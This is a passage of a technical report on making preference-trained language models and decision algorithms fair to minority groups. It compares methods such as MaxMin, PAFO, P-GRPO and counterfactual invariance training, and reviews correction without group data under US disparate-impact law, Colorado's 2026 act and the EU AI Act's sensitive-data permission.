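MaxMin needs enough comparisons from the small group to learn that group's reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin served it nearly as well as the majority.

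Their alternative assumes that different groups value many of the same traits but give them different weights. One group may care only about brevity, while another gives brevity a weight of 30% and cheerfulness 70%. The method learns to recognise the traits from all groups' comparisons, and learns each group's weights from that group's comparisons. It then trains the policy for the group with the lowest reward, as MaxMin does.

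Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, not the group's own number. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons come from the minority, this makes the error bound about ten times smaller than one based on those 10 alone. The statement can't be correct for every group, because the same bound would apply to a group with no comparisons, even though the data would contain no information about its weights. A more sensible claim is that a few weights take less data to learn than a whole reward model.

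The researchers tested the method with simulated groups on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics and replies to a single message. The majority wanted short film reviews, while the minority wanted positive and fairly short ones. In school mathematics, the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations, though both gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the average scores for reviews and mathematics, judged by the minority's standards.

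| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, sharing traits did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains little from the majority's data and the shared traits fit it less well. MaxMin scored higher in mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% minority. More data shouldn't make a method worse, so the results probably vary a good deal between training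 runs.

### Separate and personalised rewards

A system can also keep the groups' rewards separate and use the one that fits the person asking. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the texts they had preferred, then trained a simple reward model for each cluster.

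| Raters | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the best result at first | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, but the group that started with the best result ended with the worst.

These results are weak evidence about minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, but both groups had 20 raters, so differences in group size can't explain the original gap. The single reward model was less accurate than guessing, which made it an easy baseline to beat. The researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing, or about 80 comparisons per group, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. They also didn't train a policy.

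Giving the reward model information about individual users doesn't solve the problem either. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that receive a user's identifier or past choices, and found that they were still much less accurate for people with unusual preferences. With one of the better methods, accuracy was 89% for the majority and 70% for the 15% of users whose preferences were least common. Most of the training data still came from people with common preferences, so the model learned those best.

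PAFO trains in three stages:

1. It trains a personalised reward model on everyone. Because most users belong to the majority, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. It continues training copies of this model on each minority group's data, which produces a specialist for each minority.
3. It trains a single model to match the specialist for each user's group, as well as the users' recorded choices.

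In the last stage, the specialist supplies a probability instead of a single choice. If a user in B once chose a long answer by mistake, the record contains only that choice, but B's specialist may still give the short answer a 90% chance of being preferred. The finished model requires the user's identifier and history, but not their group.

The table shows how often the reward models predicted users' choices correctly. In the second dataset, three minorities each made up 5% of users.

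| Reward model | First dataset, minority | First dataset, majority | Second dataset, minorities | Second dataset, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO was more accurate than the personalised model for both groups in both datasets. In the first dataset, reweighting also helped both groups, and PAFO's minority accuracy was less than two points higher than reweighting's. Reweighting helped the minority at the majority's expense only in the second dataset, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a method that makes this trade-off. PAFO achieved only about a third of the gain that the minority specialists achieved. These tests measured the reward model's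 accuracy, so they don't show whether minority users would get better answers from a policy trained on it.

### Comparing rewards within a preference group

The policy's training can also take account of groups. When GRPO compares the answers to a prompt, it subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by their standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose a version called P-GRPO. It uses the average and standard deviation of all rewards so far for users with similar preferences:

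(reward − the preference group's past average) / the preference group's standard deviation

Suppose past rewards for users like those in B average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the training signal from two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one. A positive signal makes an answer more likely.

| Prompt from a user in B | Rewards | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
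| Easy | 0.45 and 0.55 | −1 and +1 | +1.5 and +2.5 |
| Hard | 0.10 and 0.20 | −1 and +1 | −2 and −1 |

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because it ignores how reward distributions differ between groups. But by their own formula, GRPO already compares answers to the same prompt for the same user, so a low average reward in B cancels out. P-GRPO instead changes how much each prompt counts. It still gets a training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers get the same reward, whereas GRPO gets none. It also divides by the preference group's standard deviation, which keeps groups with widely spread rewards from dominating training.

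The main experiment used the film histories of 6,000 people. The policy had to pick the film a user watched next, and the researchers sorted users into clusters by their profiles.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalising by cluster within each training batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Inferring each user's hidden preferences (VPL) | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
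| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO made the policy more accurate but barely narrowed the gap. In another test with four films to choose from, it raised accuracy by only two points. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, so the method depends on finding clusters that reflect real differences in preference.

P-GRPO also did better than GRPO at imitating users' book reviews and at describing the music they would play next, as judged by another language model. For the book reviews, though, the researchers had no user profiles and used each review's star rating as its group. That test shows that the policy can write in the tone of a two-star or five-star review, but it gives little evidence about groups of people.

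### Training for the same answer across identities

Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training made a policy's answers depend more on race and gender. They tested four ways to prevent this, all of which use pairs of prompts that differ only in the identity of the person described.

| Method | What training encourages | Faults that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | The same probability for each next word under both prompts | Short phrases about identity, after which the two answers drift apart |
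| Reward symmetrisation | Answers with a high average reward under the two prompts | Whole paragraphs about identity that nobody asked for |
| Reward expectation matching | Equal average rewards for answers to the two prompts | Remarks about diversity and changes in the advice |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Answers that would score equally well if written for the same person | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

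Reward symmetrisation corrects the scores of a finished reward model, without retraining the model, by averaging the scores an answer gets under each group's version of the prompt. However, averaging doesn't remove unequal treatment. An answer that scores 4 under the woman's version and 1 under the man's averages 2.5, so it beats an answer that scores 2.2 under both.

Reward expectation matching has a different problem because it compares scores given under different prompts. If the man's prompt adds 0.24 to every score, the method treats two identical sets of answers as unequal and pushes the policy to make them different.

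The transformed version solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for the man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the woman's prompt. Suppose these answers average 2.4 and the ones written for the woman average 3.0. The bonus for the man's prompt can't affect this difference of 0.6, because neither set was scored under that prompt. The method then repeats the comparison under the man's prompt.

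The method reduces the difference by giving less credit to the better answers in the set with the higher average and more credit to the better answers in the other set. This could make the answers for one person worse, but the ordinary reward still encourages better answers to both prompts. All the methods ended with similar rewards on prompts that mention no people.

The language models that judged the answers rated the transformed version highest. Response matching did well when the policy had to answer yes or no, but much worse when it could write freely, so a test that allows only fixed choices can miss unequal treatment. Every method slowed the growth of bias without stopping it. The starting model treated people more equally than any of the trained ones, but it was unhelpful.

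The experiments covered only race (Black and white people) and gender (women and men). Changing "he" to "she" is also much easier than rewriting an answer for someone of another religion or with a disability, which usually requires changing more than one word.

### When to give the same answer

Identity should sometimes affect an answer. Demir and colleagues label a pair of prompts *invariant* if both people should get the same response, *dependent* if a correct response requires information about identity, and *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable. Anyone who labels a pair dependent must state what should differ. When the researchers trained on all three kinds of prompts but applied their methods only to the invariant ones, the answers to dependent prompts kept their quality. The labels involve value judgments, and Demir and colleagues describe them as contestable.

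Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction between characteristics. In their example, a teaching chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not gender. Wang and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be better than personalisation for factual information and in safety-critical uses. For example, a user who wants to hear that a dangerous dose is safe still needs the correct one. Wang and colleagues also warn that fitting answers to people's existing views could increase polarisation.

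Differences in taste are a better reason to personalise, but a group's typical taste is a poor guide to any one member's. Suppose 20% of the 800 people in group A and 70% of the 200 people in group B prefer short answers.

| Policy | People in A who get the length they prefer | People in B who get the length they prefer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers for everyone | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Long answers for A, short ones for B | 640 | 140 | 780 |
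| The length each person asks for | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Choosing the length by group serves 80 more people in total than giving everyone long answers. But it gives short answers to 60 people in B who wanted long ones, only because of their group. If the system follows what each person asks for, it doesn't have to guess what they want from their identity.

Invariance and personalisation are then compatible. Two people who ask for a short answer should get equally good short answers, whatever their race or gender, and someone who asks for a long answer should get a long one. FARO's counterfactual constraint has this form if the stated preference is the characteristic allowed to affect the answer. The conflict remains when a system learns preferences from a person's history, as PAFO does, because the history may also reveal their identity. A developer can test for this by changing only the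 clues to identity in the history and checking whether answer quality changes.

### Evidence from AI developers

Wang and colleagues work at Apple, and Demir and colleagues did their research at Meta. Both teams trained openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their experiments don't show what either company does in its products.

OpenAI has studied whether a chatbot treats users differently depending on their names. According to Demir and colleagues, OpenAI used a language model to compare the responses and judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. This method can detect differences in content that a count of shared words would miss. Demir and colleagues object that OpenAI applied the same judgment to every task, without specifying when a difference between users was justified.

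A check for stereotypes also misses some of the harms in this section. A chatbot can give one group less accurate answers, or long answers that most of the group dislikes, without using any stereotypes. To find such harms, a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each group and ask the users themselves which answers they prefer.

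## Correcting when group membership is unknown or may not lawfully be used

To find out whether a system serves one group worse, an organisation has to know who belongs to the group. Many organisations never ask, and some that know are not legally allowed to use the information. How much this matters depends on whether they want to use group membership to measure a gap, train a corrected model or decide an individual case. Every correction in this report needs it for measurement, but the corrections differ in whether they need it for training or individual decisions.

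| Correction | Needs the group to train or adjust the model | Needs the group to decide each case |
|---|---|---|
| New target | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | No |
| Fairness constraint in training | Yes | No |
| Recalibration by group | Yes | Yes |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes |

### Why leaving the group out does not remove the bias

The simplest policy is to delete group membership from a model's inputs, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the other inputs often contain the same information. A browsing history or the name on a CV can reveal a person's gender. They measure how much the inputs reveal by training a second model to guess group membership from those inputs. They then calculate how often this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. The result is 50% if the inputs reveal nothing and 100% if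 they reveal everything.

Removing all information about group membership from a model's inputs doesn't correct a biased label. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs was biased even though it never received patients' race. Deleting group membership also rules out some corrections, such as dividing a score by the group's recording rate.

### Inferring the group from names and places

Organisations that lack data on race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does for its housing ads. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. A neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of B and 1 in every 1,000 members of A. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A, which add up to 1.8. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood therefore has a 1.2/1.8, or 67%, chance of belonging to B. The calculation assumes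 that within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

An auditor who assigns each person to their more likely group will misclassify some people. The table shows how these errors could change the measured gap in selection rates for the service's original model.

| Method of assigning groups | Selected among those counted as A | Selected among those counted as B | Measured gap |
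|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Random mistakes for 10% of A and 20% of B | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Correct for everyone except the half of B near the office | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

Random mistakes mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. The auditor can correct for this with

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of people counted as A and as B who really belong there. Here they are 95% and 67%, so the measured gap is about 61% of the true one. To estimate a and b, the auditor could ask a sample of people which group they belong to.

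The third row uses the earlier example, in which half of group B lives far from the office and the records capture only 10% of that half's need. The auditor guesses group membership from neighbourhood, which correctly places these people in B but counts the members of B who live near the office as A. Neighbourhood affects both the guess and the label, so the measured gap is twice the true one. The formula would make the estimate worse, because it assumes that mistakes in guessing membership are unrelated to selection.

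### Correcting for substitute groups

Another option is to correct the model for substitute groups whose membership the organisation knows, and hope that the unknown groups also benefit. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Proxy Fairness* on data where they knew the true groups. They added a constant to a trained model's scores for each substitute group, chosen so that the share selected in that group matched the share with a positive label. Then, using new data, they measured the average difference between these two shares in the true groups.

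| Task | True groups | Substitute groups | Error before | Error after correcting for substitutes | Error after correcting for true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending local businesses | Three sizes of business | Number of photos from users | 9.3 points | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Choosing which search results to show | About 500 providers | 100 bands of provider size | 16.1 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| Matching descriptions of businesses | 16 regions | Chain or not | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
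| Predicting high incomes | Race | Gender | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Predicting high incomes | Gender | Race | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Correcting for substitutes reduced the error in every row, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In the fourth row, correcting for gender worked almost as well as correcting for race, which surprised the researchers. But when they aimed for equal opportunity instead, correcting for gender reduced the error for racial groups only from 8.7 to 8.5 points, while correcting for race reduced it to 4.7.

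In a recommendation task with 24 languages, correcting for the languages themselves removed the error in the training data but raised it from 24.0 to 25.3 points on new data, because some languages had too few examples to estimate a reliable constant.

Gupta and colleagues also analyse when the method should help. If some models satisfy the constraints for both the true and the substitute groups, the correction doesn't move the model further from those models, under simplifying assumptions. If no model satisfies both sets of constraints, the correction can make the model less accurate and less fair. An organisation that doesn't know the true groups can't easily tell which case applies.

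The measure in these experiments also relies on the labels, so the service's original model would have an error of zero.

### Protecting any group above a certain size

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) proposes a method that doesn't require the designer to name any groups. The designer chooses only the size of the smallest group to protect, such as 20% of the population. In a simplified version, training minimises the average loss of the 20% of people with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least 20% of the population can have a higher average loss than that. The published version ignores everyone whose loss is below a cut-off and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it.

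Hashimoto and colleagues were particularly concerned about services that retrain on data from their own users. If a service works badly for a group, some of its members leave, so the next round of training includes less data from that group and the service works even worse for those who remain.

The main objection is that a person can have a high loss because their label is wrong. The earlier model, which has data on need but none on past use or group, gives everyone with high need a score of 0.82. Its largest losses come from the 90 people whose need went unrecorded, because it scores them high and their label is negative. The worst-served 20% consists of these 90 people and 110 others with high need whose label is positive. The score that minimises their average squared error is 110/200, or 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 would then exclude everyone, although the original scores ranked the people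 with high need at the top.

The worst-group objective failed in the same way when group B's labels were biased, but in that case the designer could at least audit group B. Without a named group to audit, the designer would have to check a sample of the people with the largest losses.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, which is using a neutral rule that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In lending, the test for disparate impact is called the "effects test", according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

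In a typical disparate-impact case, the claimant first shows that a rule harms a group disproportionately. If the organisation replies that the rule serves a legitimate need, the claimant can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve that need. A developer can search for such alternatives by training several models and comparing their performance and their gaps between groups. For example, changing the hospital models' label from total cost to avoidable cost selected more Black patients and also served the programme's purpose better. The developer needs group membership only to compare the finished models.

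The federal government has largely stopped requiring such searches. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer advocacy organisation. Several agencies have since changed their rules:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the effects test. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July 2026.
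- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department will no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

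These changes do not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. For credit, the CFPB believes the "statutory language does not authorize disparate-impact liability" (quoted by KPMG). Courts may disagree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

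State law also still applies. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

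### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required organisations using AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. An organisation must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain within 30 days what role the system played. On request, it must tell them how to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, offer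 a review by a person with authority to change the decision.

The act does not require anyone to test for gaps between groups or correct them. Developers and users of these systems remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new act is not a defence.

Individual rights like these are poorly suited to finding label bias. A person in group B whose need went unrecorded has no error to correct, because the records accurately show that they rarely used the service. The act also excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction. A reviewer who looked at evidence of need could help that person, but reviewing one case at a time is unlikely to reveal a 40-point gap.

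The act's exemptions also cover several of the systems in earlier sections. The act does not apply to advertising or fraud prevention, and it exempts hospitals' decisions about patients from most of its requirements.

The state attorney general has to write detailed rules before the act takes effect, and published an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses need at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general's office has promised only that it will at first focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

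### The European Union's permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among these categories. The EU's AI Act created an exception that allows developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, to process such data to detect and correct bias.

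In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. All of them must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
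- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- The organisation restricts and documents access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits and strong safeguards, according to National Law Review. Some of these conditions make it harder to check a correction. An outside auditor may be unable to get the data, although an organisation could run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. Deleting the data early is riskier because bias can change after testing. The bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction between the tests and the pilot, and a city that had deleted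 its group data after the tests would have needed to collect it again to notice.

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The permission already applies, so developers can use it to prepare. In December 2026, a European company may use sensitive data to look for bias in a hiring model, but the AI Act does not yet require it to do so. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a creates no duty. Ordinary discrimination law applies in both cases.

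### A new target and group thresholds under these laws

A new target label is easier to defend than group thresholds in both legal systems, because it applies one rule to everyone and the finished model doesn't need group membership as an input. In the United States, a critic could still claim that the designer chose the label to change the racial mix of the people selected. The best answer is evidence that the new label measures the goal better, as avoidable cost did for the hospital programme. In the EU, Article 4a lets a developer use group data to measure the gap between groups under the old and new labels, and then delete that data.

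Setting different thresholds by race or sex is disparate treatment on its face. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, with no exception for tests that understate one group's ability. The earlier thresholds of 0.495 for A and 0.275 for B would therefore be unlawful for a hiring test if the groups were racial, even though they amounted to a single threshold for estimated need. The CFPB's new rule also keeps the ban on disparate treatment in lending, as KPMG notes.

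EU law similarly prohibits direct discrimination, with an exception for "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. In employment cases, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for equally qualified women when the employor also considers each candidate individually. An automatic group threshold would be hard to fit within that exception. Article 4a doesn't help much either, because group thresholds require knowing each new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use, while the article requires deleting that data once the bias has been corrected.

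An organisation can sometimes correct scores without knowing anyone's group by measuring what causes the records to miss people. In the earlier example where recording depended on distance from the office, dividing by group B's average recording rate gave scores of 0.90 and 0.10 to two people who were equally likely to have high need. Dividing by the rate for each person's distance is more accurate and gives both people 0.50. This correction requires an audit sample from both areas, and a court might still ask whether the service chose distance as a substitute for race.

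### The case for and against group-aware correction

Supporters of group-aware correction argue that a neutral rule can exclude people without anyone intending it. The cost label could understate Black patients' illness even if no one at the hospital was prejudiced, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would probably not apply. The European Union's amending regulation calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest" because they protect people from discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for which Smith writes, describes civil rights laws as "foundational to a healthy democracy" and praises the attorneys general for continuing to enforce them.

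Opponents argue that the law should protect individuals rather than equalise results between groups. Executive Order 14281 makes this case against disparate-impact liability, arguing that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers and other organisations to consider race and balance their results, even when they have applied the same standard to everyone. On this view, a gap in results is not proof of unfairness, and a person in group A who loses a place because of a separate threshold bears the consequences of an error they did not make.

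When the scores are already accurate, the opponents' argument is strong against thresholds that equalise results. It is weaker when the scores understate one group's need, and it hardly applies to a new target, which applies the same rule to everyone.

Measurement is harder to agree on. Someone who wants decisions to ignore race may also object to organisations recording it, and collecting sensitive data risks leaks and misuse. But an organisation without any group data can't show that its rule is neutral in practice. Removing liability for disparate impact also gives a lender less reason to look for a gap or pay for an audit sample, even when a better label would help it make more good loans.
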